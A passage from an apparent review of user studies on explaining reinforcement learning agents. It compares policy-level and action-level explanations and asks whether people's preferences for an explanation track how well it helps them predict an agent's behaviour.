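The generated summaries were mostly accurate. Six graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning watched the agents and wrote their own summaries, which the researchers split into separate points. On average, these experts' judgements supported 84 per cent of the points in the generated summaries, counting partial matches as half. All six experts rejected one claim, that an agent in a different grid frequently checked for walls. Participants in the preference study had no expert summaries to compare with the text, so they may not have noticed such errors.

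In a second task, participants received a summary in one of the two formats and picked the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. But participants who received the text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent (p = 0.0008).

People don't always favour a new format this strongly. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two policy-level summaries of how a team of agents coordinates its tasks. Twenty people used both. The new summary helped them answer questions about coordination, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. According to the paper, this may be because the older version resembled a flowchart, a format they already knew. Familiarity may have helped SySLLM, since nearly everyone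 is used to reading a paragraph of text.

### Two explanations of one decision

COViz, short for Counterfactual Outcome Visualization, shows what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* with agents that drive on a simulated motorway. At a chosen moment, the method makes the agent take its second-best action and then lets it continue under its usual policy for seven steps. A video shows the agent's real car in green and uses a moving red rectangle to show where the car would have gone.

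They compared this with reward decomposition, which splits an action value into the parts that come from different rewards:

Q(s, a) = Q_speed(s, a) + Q_lane change(s, a) + Q_right lane(s, a)

For instance, if moving right is worth 9, a bar chart might show that 6 comes from being in the right-hand lane, 2 from changing lanes and 1 from driving fast. Both techniques are action-level, but the video covers only the next few steps, while the bars include all the future reward the agent expects.

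Participants saw four moments for each of three agents and judged which of two rewards, such as high speed or changing lanes, mattered more to the agent. In the first study, 115 people were divided into four groups. One group saw the videos, one saw the bars, one saw both, and one saw only a summary of the agent's behaviour, with no explanation of individual decisions. In the second study, 49 people used all three action-level explanations, each with a different agent, and then ranked the explanations.

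| Explanation | Correct, study 1 | Satisfaction out of 7, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction out of 7, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome video | 42% | 4.90 | 40% | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 | 48% | 5.06 |
| Both | 64% | 5.29 | 63% | 5.04 |
| Summary only | 31% | 5.40 | Not tested | Not tested |

In both studies, people who had both the video and the bars answered significantly more questions correctly than people who had either alone. Differences in satisfaction and confidence were not significant. In the first study, the summary-only group had the lowest score but the highest average satisfaction. That group had only a policy-level explanation, so these ratings are not evidence that adding action-level explanations made people more satisfied.

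Participants in the second study showed much clearer preferences in their rankings than in their ratings, so collecting only ratings would have missed most of the difference. Of the 49 participants, 28 (57 per cent) ranked the outcome video first, compared with the 16 or so expected from an even split among the three explanations, and 26 (53 per cent) ranked the combination last. Their average satisfaction with the three explanations differed by only 0.12 points on a seven-point scale.

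Some participants' reasons concerned the medium more than the content. One wrote that "video is always easy for me to comprehend", and another found the graph "more efficient". A participant who favoured the combination thought it more instructive to see the values before watching the video. Someone else found the combination "too confusing", which fits the researchers' suggestion that it demanded too much mental effort.

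This result conflicts with the preference for ample information in the 2018 survey. The combination contained more information than either of its parts, yet about half the participants liked it least. They may have ranked it low partly because Amitai and colleagues always showed it last, when people were likely to be most tired. Its bar chart was also more complicated, since it covered both the agent's action and the alternative, while the chart shown alone covered only the agent's action. A version that let people open the chart when they wanted it might have ranked higher, and the researchers suggest something similar for future work.

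### Adding saliency maps to a policy summary

The second COViz study used only action-level explanations, so its rankings can't show which level people prefer. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing this in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, where they varied a policy summary and an action-level explanation separately. Their agents played Pacman, a game in which the player eats pills in a maze and avoids ghosts.

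The summary consisted of five short clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose the clips for half the participants. The other half saw clips picked at random from recorded games, so common situations were more likely to appear. Half of each group also saw a saliency map that marked the most influential parts of the screen in green. The resulting four groups had 133 people in total.

For each of three agents, participants picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy and described that strategy. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf.

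| Clips | Saliency map | Score for picking objects | Correct comparisons | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

In the task about strategy, clips of important moments led to significantly higher satisfaction, with or without the map. Adding the map didn't significantly raise satisfaction with either set of clips. After the comparisons between agents, neither the choice of clips nor the map significantly affected satisfaction.

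The results for performance were similar. Seeing clips of important moments helped people pick the right objects, and also helped them choose the better agent when there was no map. The map's clearest benefit was to people's written descriptions of strategy. Among people who saw the important clips, these scored 2.13 with the map and 1.50 without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.088).

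Some participants disliked the map. One didn't believe it was "useful or relevant", and another thought the green area needed to be bigger or more prominent. Huber and colleagues point out that the colouring was hard to follow in a moving video, and that laypeople had no experience interpreting it. In pilot studies, some people took widely scattered highlights as a sign of a good agent, when the agent had not yet learned which parts of the screen were important.

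The satisfaction scores with and without the map aren't entirely comparable, because only people who saw the map rated whether the green highlighting had been useful, and this rating counted towards their average. Among people shown important clips, the average was 0.11 points lower with the map. That would happen if people who saw the map rated the highlighting about half a point below the other items, even if the map didn't affect their opinion of the clips.

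No group in Huber and colleagues' study received action-level explanations alone. They explain that this is impossible in principle, because anyone who explains single decisions has to choose which ones, and this choice conveys something about the policy. The choice of decisions affected satisfaction more than the saliency maps did. It can also affect any comparison of levels, since participants who see action-level explanations of dull moments may reject them because of the moments rather than the level.

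### Important moments or reasons for ordinary ones

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the same design but replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. They expected the bars to be easier to interpret because the bars directly show how much reward of each kind the agent expects. They analysed answers from 127 people about agents driving on a motorway and from 159 others about agents playing Pacman.

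As in the COViz studies, participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized. People who saw reward bars did significantly better in both settings than people who saw only clips. Showing important moments instead of random ones helped only in Pacman, and only without reward bars. Reward bars with important moments gave no significant advantage over reward bars with random moments.

Combining important clips with bars may still have helped in harder cases. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so its priorities were fairly close. The success rate for this agent was 55 per cent with important clips and bars, 44 with random clips and bars, 26 with important clips alone and 18 with random clips alone. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap a good deal.

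Satisfaction varied much less than performance. On the motorway, satisfaction didn't differ between the groups. In Pacman, the three groups that received reward bars, important moments or both gave average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, while the group that saw only random clips averaged 4.93. The paper reports no significance test for that gap.

Two of these groups allow a rough comparison of policy-level and action-level explanations. One saw a policy-level summary made up of important moments with no further explanation. The other saw ordinary moments with reward bars, which explain individual decisions. The second group was significantly better at judging the agents' priorities in both settings, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. This doesn't support a general preference for policy-level explanations, although ratings may fail to show a clear preference, as happened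 in the COViz study.

The comparison is also uneven in two ways. Interpreting bars takes time, so Septon and colleagues showed them beside still images, while the other groups watched videos. Losing the video could have offset any satisfaction people gained from the bars. The researchers also acknowledge that the task suited the bars, because participants had to identify the agent's priorities, which the bars displayed. A question about how the agent moves through the maze might have favoured the clips.

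### Naming the action that comes later

Ratings also provide some evidence about the time span that action-level explanations cover. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) bases explanations on opportunity chains, in which one event makes a second possible and the second causes a third. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building a barracks allows the player to train soldiers, who can then attack. A distal explanation of the current action names a later action that the current one makes possible. The method predicts this later action with a neural network trained on sequences from the agent's games.

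The researchers chose this approach after studying how people themselves explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty participants watched an agent play and wrote 240 explanations. References to time, mainly to what the agent would do later, were the third most common element, after actions and features of the game. But participants had to predict the agent's next action on the same page where they wrote each explanation, so the task may have led them to think about the future.

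In the main study, 90 people saw agents in three scenarios made with StarCraft II: fighting an enemy, rescuing a missing unit, and building something with the participant. Everyone received distal explanations in one scenario, causal explanations in another, and no explanation in the third. They rated the explanations on five-point scales and then predicted what the agent would do next or, in the building task, said what they would do next themselves.

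The table compares the two types of explanation. For the ratings, it gives the share of answers that were 5, the highest possible.

| Measure | Fighting: causal / distal | Rescue: causal / distal | Building together: causal / distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45% / 56% | 35% / 33% | 20% / 40% |
| Sufficient | 40% / 56% | 34% / 35% | 18% / 41% |
| Satisfying | 40% / 46% | 36% / 29% | 23% / 42% |
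| Helps understanding | 39% / 46% | 37% / 35% | 19% / 42% |
| Correct answers | 53% / 60% | 71% / 80% | 50% / 81% |

Distal explanations received significantly more top ratings on all four scales in the building task, and for sufficiency in the fighting scenario. In the rescue, people liked the two types about equally. Distal explanations led to significantly more correct answers only in the building task. (For causal explanations in the fighting scenario, the paper prints both 53 and 50 per cent, but only 53 fits its test statistics.)

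The differences in ratings are less certain than the p-values suggest. Each group had 30 people who gave four ratings each, and the tests treated these as 120 independent answers, but someone who likes one explanation of a given type will probably like the next one too. At the extreme, if each person gave the same rating all four times, only one of the five significant differences would remain significant, and only barely (p = 0.049). The actual dependence between ratings is somewhere between none and this extreme, so the preference in the building task is fairly credible, but the one in the fighting scenario is doubtful.

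The two types of explanation differ in other ways besides scope. In one example, the agent trains a soldier instead of building a barracks. The 28-word causal explanation is that this gives the agent more units, which serves its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. The 37-word distal explanation adds that training the soldier makes an attack possible, and that the agent has fewer units than "the optimal number 18". People may have found the distal explanation more complete because of the number or the extra length.

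Both explanations mention the final goal, so the comparison tests whether people prefer an explanation with an intermediate step and some extra detail, not whether they prefer immediate or distant consequences. They clearly preferred the longer explanation only in the building task, where they had to choose an action that would help the agent. Knowing what the agent was preparing to do was directly useful there, whereas in the other scenarios they only had to watch and predict. To test scope itself, Madumal and colleagues would have needed to compare an explanation that stopped at the immediate effect, such as having one more soldier, with one of similar length that described only the eventual attack.

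## Studies that measure both preference and prediction

Just over half the people in the second COViz study gave their lowest ranking to the explanation that had led to the most correct answers. If that happens often, preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help. Five other studies compared what people liked with what they could do after reading an explanation. The two measures diverged in three of these studies and partly agreed in the other two.

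### Four explanations of a search-and-rescue team

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested explanations of two simulated agents searching a grid of 20 rooms. A medic rescues victims, and an engineer clears rubble that may be hiding them. The agents might explore every room first, deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, or walk a fixed route and ignore both. The researchers wrote these behaviours as rules instead of training the agents, so they knew the true reason for each move. The 29 participants, mostly university students, did not know which behaviour they were watching.

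Two of the four explanation types start from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. The conditions that lead from the top of the tree to a given move form a decision path. In the first type, a large language model turns this path into a short explanation. The second type, the template, puts the path into words using fixed sentence patterns.

For the third type, the language model received examples of situations and the agent's actions in them, but no decision path. A human expert wrote the fourth type.

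A decision path can contain a lot of unnecessary information. In one example from the paper, 29 of the path's 32 conditions concern what a room doesn't contain or who isn't in it. The two-sentence model explanation for this path, written by a person, attributes the engineer's move east to rubble two rooms away and adds that the engineer seems to be looking mainly for rubble. This is an action-level explanation with a short claim about the agent's strategy.

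In the prediction task, participants watched an animation, predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. In the preference task, which used different cases, they compared two explanations and marked on a five-point scale which was more helpful for understanding the agent's next action. The animation in this task also showed what the agent did afterwards, so participants could check the explanations against the agent's behaviour.

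The table compares the decision-path explanations with each alternative. An odds ratio above 1 means that people were more likely to predict correctly with the decision-path explanations. The main text and the appendix assign the same three ratios to different comparisons.

| Alternative | Odds ratio, main text | Odds ratio, appendix | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled states | 14.2 | 18.1 | No significant difference (p = 0.28) |
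| Template | 18.1 | 4.0 | Decision path |
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 | Not compared |
| Human expert | No significant difference | No significant difference | Expert |

The appendix is probably right. Participants made about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any one type, so the comparison with no explanation should have the smallest standard error, and the ratio of 14.2 has the smallest.

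In either version, people predicted far better with decision-path explanations than with explanations based on sampled states. If they had got half their predictions right with sampled states, an odds ratio of 14 would mean they got 93 per cent right with decision paths. The size of the ratio is uncertain, but the lower end of its 95 per cent range is above 5.

The ratios also suggest that participants predicted no better with the sampled-state explanations than with no explanation. Yet they liked them about as much as the decision-path ones. The 81 answers were enough to rule out a strong preference either way, but not a slight one. According to the paper's introduction, people preferred the decision-path explanations to those from the baseline methods, but this is true only of the template.

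### Why people liked explanations that did not help

The sampled-state explanations often described a plausible but wrong purpose for the agent. Zhang and colleagues checked explanations by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, of agents walking the fixed route. Only 5 per cent of the explanations based on sampled states identified the agent's strategy, compared with 80 per cent of those based on decision paths. Without the path, GPT-4 tended to explain the agent's actions as an attempt to rescue people as quickly as possible.

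In interviews, some participants admitted that a sampled-state explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still preferred it or liked it equally. They reasoned that it could have been true of an agent with a different policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people tend to accept explanations too generously.

Participants also marked any statements they thought were false. Their marks weren't significantly related to whether an explanation contained invented facts (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.61). The researchers conclude that people couldn't detect inventions, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 10, so the data don't rule out that people could detect them well. Still, the study provides no evidence that readers can be relied on to catch errors.

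The evidence that participants preferred the expert's explanations is stronger than the evidence that these explanations were no better for prediction. Participants gave about three preference answers each, and the test treated these as independent, but the result would remain significant (p of about 0.03) even if each person's answers were identical. The prediction result rests on only 16 pairs of predictions in which one explanation led to a correct answer and the other didn't. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and only a split of 13 to 3 or more would have been significant. The paper doesn't report which explanation led to the correct answer in the 10 pairs, so participants may or may not have predicted better with the expert's explanations.

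The template listed every condition in the decision path that the language model's explanation was based on, but people liked it less and predicted less accurately with it. If the explanations resembled the published example, this suggests that participants did better with a few relevant facts and a purpose than with a complete list. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the preference for ample information in the 2018 survey, because most of the template's conditions were irrelevant to the move.

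### A language model as the judge

Zhang and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4o rank three types of explanation from best to worst: decision-path, sampled-state, and those written by a model that saw only the current situation. It mostly ranked the decision-path version first. For GPT-4's explanations of agents that dealt with rubble and victims immediately, it ranked the decision-path version most correct in 50 per cent of cases, the sampled-state version in 29 per cent and the current-situation version in 21 per cent.

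The judge's ranking doesn't necessarily conflict with the responses of the human participants, who had no clear preference between decision paths and sampled states, because the judge had information they lacked. For each move, it received a true explanation generated from the agent's rules and ranked the others by how well they matched it, for instance in identifying the agent's goal. The participants had to decide what was helpful without knowing the true reason for the move.

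The judge's rankings therefore measure accuracy rather than what people would prefer, and they agree with the prediction results. The judge also never ranked the template or the expert's explanations, so its rankings can't be used to check the two clearest human preferences.

### The same policy as a tree, text or a program

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the explanations differed in content as well as wording. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) kept the content the same and changed only the format.

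The agent was a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. All the explanations were policy-level and described the same decision tree, in which at most three yes-or-no questions determine the car's action. One group saw the tree itself. Another read a paragraph of text generated from it, and a third read a "modified text" with simpler wording and indented lines. The fourth saw a program of if–else statements. The analysis covered 231 people recruited on Mechanical Turk.

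Each participant first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options and stating their confidence. After that, they did the same tasks with an explanation. Tambwekar and Gombolay combined correctness and confidence into one score:

score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b

The first sum covers the four predictions made with an explanation, and the second covers the four made without one. δ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and it is multiplied by the confidence c, which runs from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 before the explanation and right with a confidence of 0.8 afterwards would gain 1.4 points on that question.

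Participants then rated how useful and easy to use the agent seemed, their attitude to it, whether they would use it, and how much they trusted it.

| Comparison | Predictions | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tree against modified text | Tree: 1.3 more correct out of 4, and a score 2.5 points higher | Modified text: more useful |
| Tree against basic text | Tree: 1.1 more correct out of 4 | No significant difference reported |
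| Program against modified text | Program: a score 1.4 points higher | Modified text: more useful, easier to use, and more likely to be used |

The abstract describes a trade-off in which people found language more usable but predicted better with a tree. Modified text was rated significantly higher than the tree on only one of the five scales, usefulness (p ≈ 0.02). The paper reports no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and either text. Its usefulness estimates are on a mathematically transformed scale, so they don't show how many rating points separated modified text from the tree.

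The program is a clearer example of the trade-off. People rated it below the modified text on three scales, but their scores improved more with the program. One participant called it "functionally useless", and another said it made them doubt their first choice.

The best format also depends on the reader's experience of computer science. People predicted better with the tree or the program than with modified text, but the difference was smaller for those with little experience, who made up most of the sample. More experienced people also rated the text less favourably relative to the program. The format with the best average result across both groups may therefore not suit either group especially well.

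The ratings also depended on things other than the explanation. The introductory video showed the car reaching a finish line in half the conditions and crashing in the other half, although the policy was the same. People who saw the crash had a significantly worse attitude to the agent, but their prediction scores were no different. The questions may have contributed to this because they were about "this explainable agent" as a whole, so a person who found the explanation clear could still give a low rating because they disliked the idea of using a car that crashes.

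### Identifying Ms. Pacman's goal

People can predict an agent's next few moves without knowing its goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the alternative test that Gyevnar and Towers had proposed. In this test, people identify the goal of an agent trained on one of several rewards.

The researchers trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman. One earned a reward for eating dots, and another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills made vulnerable. The third earned a reward for every moment it stayed alive, and the fourth lost reward for the same thing, so it tried to die quickly.

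All 100 participants used four types of explanation and answered four questions with each. Two types covered the future: a video of the agent acting in a similar situation from its training, and a description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps. The other two covered only the next action. One named the action in words, and the other was a saliency map of what had influenced that action.

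Guessing would get 25 per cent right on average. Participants rated their overall confidence, how easily they could identify the goal, and their understanding on five-point scales.

| Explanation | Covers | Correct | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | Future | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | Future | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
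| Next action in words | Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | Next action | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

A developer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the most accurate explanation but ranked the second most accurate last. They would also have thought that a description of the next action helped people understand almost as much as the video did, although people were nearly twice as accurate with the video.

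The description of the next action was especially misleading. With this description, participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only 28 per cent of those answers were right. A sentence such as "move left" is easy to understand, but any of the four agents might move left. People may have understood the sentence, as they reported, without noticing that it revealed little about the agent's goal.

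Towers and colleagues report that people's ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with their accuracy, but they give no correlation coefficient for either rating. The correlations would probably be low even if people judged their own understanding perfectly. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, and with three of the explanations most people were close to guessing, so differences between their scores were largely luck.

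With the video, which gave people some basis for their answers, confidence in individual answers did track accuracy. Participants were right 31 per cent of the time when unconfident, 56 per cent when confident and 60 per cent when very confident. (Only five answers were very unconfident.) People can therefore have some sense of when an explanation has worked, even if they are poor at noticing failures.

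In the study, the two types of explanation that covered the future led to higher accuracy than the two that covered only the next action. However, the goal was long-term, which favoured explanations of the future, and the four types differed in medium as well as scope.

The chart of expected rewards had another advantage. It showed negative values only for the agent that was trying to die, so participants could recognise this agent by the minus sign, and they did so half the time. Accuracy with the chart averaged about 30 per cent for the other three goals, so participants' dislike of it was justified for most goals.

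### Explanations that improved both measures

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) tested a type of explanation that did well on both predictions and ratings. The agent had to reach a green square in a small grid without touching dangerous objects. The explanations address why the agent took one route and not another.

Like reward decomposition, the method separates the effects of different rewards. The researchers trained a separate model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. It learns

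U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from source c after action a, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Because the formula uses the size of the reward and ignores its sign, U_c measures how strongly a source affects a state, whether the source is good or bad. The method simulates the agent's route and the user's alternative, and compares the average influence of each source along the two. If the alternative passes closer to dangerous blue squares, for example, the explanation mentions them and adds that the agent's own route "feels safer".

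The study had 81 participants in four groups. One group received these explanations, one saw the agent's values as a heat map of the grid, one saw the average value for each route, and one received no explanation. Everyone predicted three times whether the agent would go up or down, and saw the correct answer after each prediction. The first prediction was not part of the test. The researchers chose which object was dangerous only after it, so that everyone got it wrong and had something to learn before the two test predictions.

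| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Understandability out of 5 | Comments calling it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influences on each route | 18 of 21 (86%) | 4.38 | 81% |
| Average value of each route | 14 of 21 (67%) | 3.28 | 48% |
| Heat map of values | 12 of 19 (63%) | 3.00 | 32% |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) | Not given | Not applicable |

The new explanations had the highest average rating on every scale except trust. People who called their explanation useful were also more likely to get both predictions right, which suggests that their opinions reflected how much the explanation had helped them.

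However, the two advantages came from different comparisons. Prediction improved significantly only compared with no explanation, while the reported advantages in ratings were over the heat map and the average values. The study therefore doesn't show that the higher-rated explanation helped people predict significantly better than another explanation did. With about 20 people per group, it could easily have missed such a difference, and the prediction percentages were higher with the higher-rated explanation.

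Participants also saw the correct answers before they rated the explanations, so some may have called an explanation useful because they had done well. The paper describes no feedback on individual answers for Ms. Pacman, so participants there may have had less to base their ratings on.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a study of teams of agents, partly tests whether telling people how accurate they were makes them more likely to prefer the explanations that help them predict. In its experiment on policy summaries, participants averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the newer summary and 3.1 with the older one. Before participants rated the summaries, the researchers told them how accurate they had been. They still liked the newer summary only slightly better, and rated it significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness.

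A second experiment, with 21 people, gave a more consistent result. It tested answers to questions about when the agents do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. Each agent in the team sees only nearby squares and acts on its own, so the order of some tasks varies. The new explanations separated conditions that must hold, such as two robots both taking part in a task, from ones that may need to hold, such as another task coming first. The older method explained each agent separately and merged the results without marking anything as uncertain.

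The new explanations significantly improved people's answers to all three types of question and received significantly higher ratings on all seven scales, including understanding, satisfaction and trust. Because every participant used both methods, this is the strongest evidence that people can prefer the explanation that helps them more. Participants also received bonuses for correct answers, which gave them a reason to care whether an explanation worked.

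In both experiments where predictions and ratings clearly improved together, the better explanation contained information that the test required and the other explanations lacked. Participants had to know which objects were dangerous, or which tasks depended on others, and the new explanations stated this in ordinary words. Participants could probably tell easily that this information was useful. The motorway explanations all contained the same information, so participants could judge only how well they could use each format, which seems harder.

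### Whether preference is a measure of quality

Towers and colleagues argue that people's ratings can show only which explanation they prefer, and are weak or even misleading evidence of effectiveness. The search-and-rescue study supports this argument most directly, because people liked explanations that apparently didn't help them predict anything. A developer probably couldn't have discovered this from preferences alone.

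Tambwekar and Gombolay accept that preferences and performance can differ, but they don't conclude that developers should ignore preferences. They argue that people may be unable or unwilling to use an explanation that doesn't suit them. One participant, who described themselves as a visual learner, ignored the text and relied on the video.

How much this matters depends on how many people stop using an explanation they dislike. Suppose people predict correctly 50 per cent of the time without an explanation. They would reach 90 per cent by using a tree and 70 per cent by using a text, but they like the text better. If a share u of people use an explanation that raises accuracy from b to a, average accuracy is

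b + u(a − b)

In this invented example, average accuracy is 69 per cent if 95 per cent of people use the text. The tree would match this if only 48 per cent of people used it. A mild preference for the text is therefore no reason to choose it here, but the text is better if most people refuse to look at the tree.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues counted how many participants justified their predictions with the kind of information their explanation contained. The share was 71 per cent for the new explanations, 28 per cent for the average values and 21 per cent for the heat map. Participants who received values or a heat map relied heavily on the agent's earlier behaviour, much like those who received no explanation.

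These figures show that explanations can go largely unused, but they don't show that dislike was the reason. People may have neither liked nor used the heat map because they couldn't read it. On the motorway, people rated the tree as less useful than modified text but predicted better with the tree, so a moderately lower rating doesn't necessarily stop people from using an explanation.

Choosing explanations because people prefer them can also do harm. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a 2024 study by Silva and colleagues, who adapted explanations to individual users. People were significantly less likely to follow the system inappropriately when it balanced their preferences with their performance than when it considered preferences alone. This suggests first finding the explanations that work, then choosing among them by preference.

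Prediction is also an imperfect measure of an explanation's quality. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 explain an agent's behaviour and then predict its next move from that explanation. For agents on the fixed route, GPT-4 predicted 65 per cent of moves correctly with explanations written from sampled states and 40 per cent with explanations written from decision paths, even though those from sampled states were nearly always wrong about the agent's strategy. The samples showed that the agent usually moved north or south, which was enough to guess the next move without knowing the reason for it.

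An explanation can also score poorly on a prediction test because of its scope. When an agent was about to reach its immediate goal, the decision path contained little about what it would do afterwards. In these cases, for agents that dealt with rubble and victims immediately, GPT-4 predicted only 40 per cent of next moves from decision-path explanations, compared with 75 per cent from sampled-state ones. The decision-path explanations had all correctly identified the current goal, but they explained why the agent had just acted rather than what it would do next.

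The studies would be more informative about the value of preferences if participants could choose whether to read an explanation. In all five, the explanation was part of the assigned task, and many participants were paid. A researcher could instead put each explanation behind a button and record how often people open it, how long they keep using it over several sessions and how well they predict the agent. If people soon stopped opening a useful explanation that they had rated poorly, that would be good evidence that preferences matter for more than satisfaction.

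## How an obvious best action affects preferences

Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that the best action in their grid was usually obvious. This could explain the main result of the 2018 survey, since people have little use for an explanation of an action they could have predicted.

That leaves two ways to interpret the preference for policy-level explanations. People may prefer to know how an agent generally behaves rather than why it made one move. If so, developers should describe the agent's strategy whatever the task. Alternatively, people may value learning something new, which they rarely did from explanations of single actions in this grid. In that case, developers should explain single actions when those are puzzling, and the strategy when the actions are obvious but the strategy isn't.

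The novelty interpretation also assumes that the actions in the examples were easier to guess than the rest of the agent's route. If every action in the grid had been obvious, the policy would have been obvious too. This assumption is plausible, because someone who expects the agent to start by moving up may still not know whether it will later go through the forest or past the monster.

The survey data might have offered a rough test of the novelty reading. If the best action was obvious in most cases but not all, some pairs of explanations may have been about an action that wasn't obvious. If that reading is right, participants should have chosen action-level explanations more often in those pairs, but the paper doesn't report their choices.

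### Measuring what a viewer learns

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit. If a viewer gives the agent's possible moves the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, learning the actual move removes on average

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits. The table applies this to three invented cases.

| What the viewer learns | Probabilities beforehand | Uncertainty removed |
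|---|---|---|
| The next move, when one move is obvious | 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.35 bits |
| Which of two routes the agent will follow | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit |
| The next move, when all four are equally likely | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 bits |

In the easy task, where one move is obvious, learning the route removes nearly three times as much uncertainty as learning the move. In the hard task, where all four moves are equally likely, learning the move removes twice as much uncertainty as learning the route. Someone who cared only about reducing uncertainty would therefore prefer to learn the route in the easy task and the move in the hard one.

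The figure of 0.35 bits is an average. The expected move provides only 0.07 bits, but a move with a probability of 0.01 provides 6.6 bits. An unexpected action can therefore be very informative even in an easy task.

Uncertainty also adds up over a run. Ten independent moves, each as predictable as the obvious one, have 3.5 bits of uncertainty in total. A full account of a policy covers many moves, so it will usually remove more uncertainty than an explanation of one move, however hard the task is. The example avoids this problem because the viewer learns only which of two routes the agent will take, and a fair experiment would need a similar limit.

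These numbers measure how much a viewer learns about what the agent does, not about why it does it. An explanation of an obvious action is trivial only if the reason is obvious too. Suppose a delivery robot turns left, as everyone expected, and a viewer thinks it equally likely that the robot is avoiding a crowd or going to recharge. Learning the reason still removes one bit of uncertainty.

### When people ask for reasons

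The Frogger study offers some support for the idea that people want explanations to tell them something new. One participant complained that a rationale was "just stating the obvious", and Ehsan and colleagues found that such redundancy lowered confidence in the agent. Participants were also content with short rationales for trivial moves.

However, surprise did not strengthen the preference for fuller rationales. About as many participants preferred the complete view for an unexpected action (45 of 63) as for confidence in the agent (48). This is a poor test of the novelty interpretation, because participants only imagined being surprised and both styles explained single moves.

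People watching a game as it unfolds seem to ask for reasons more often when something surprises them. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), pairs of people watched StarCraft and discussed what they saw. Two pairs who found the play normal asked no questions about why the agent did or didn't do something. One of these viewers said, "This is a standard build." Across the study, only about half of such questions arose because people saw something unexpected or didn't see something they expected.

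*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) compared a wider range of situations. In the study, 186 people watched 16 videos showing seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and tasks the robot could not do, and indicated how the robot should respond, for instance by explaining its behaviour, apologising or asking for help. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot acted normally and successfully. This fits the novelty reading, but errors are both surprising and unwelcome, and people may want an explanation for either reason.

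What people want to know also depends on what they have just seen. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) describes an experiment in which 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. Participants thought the robot should explain itself in all six versions of the failure. If it had kept moving its arm, they wanted to know what it intended. If it had shaken its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed, and if it had done nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour. The experiment did not include a successful handover for comparison.

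Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) measured surprise directly in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. They asked 33 students, researchers and academics about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. In one example, a person asks the robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first. The robot acts on explicit beliefs and goals and is not a reinforcement learning agent.

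Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the researchers entered the ratings in their model as 1 to 5, it predicts that 42 per cent of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, compared with 89 per cent of those who rated their surprise as 3.

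The analysis used 120 answers, several from each person. Even if these were only as informative as 33 independent answers, the result would probably still be significant (p ≈ 0.02). But Wang and colleagues did not experimentally vary surprise. Some people may have found the robot more confusing than others did, and so given higher ratings and wanted more explanations.

Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation:

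| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness out of 5 |
|---|---|
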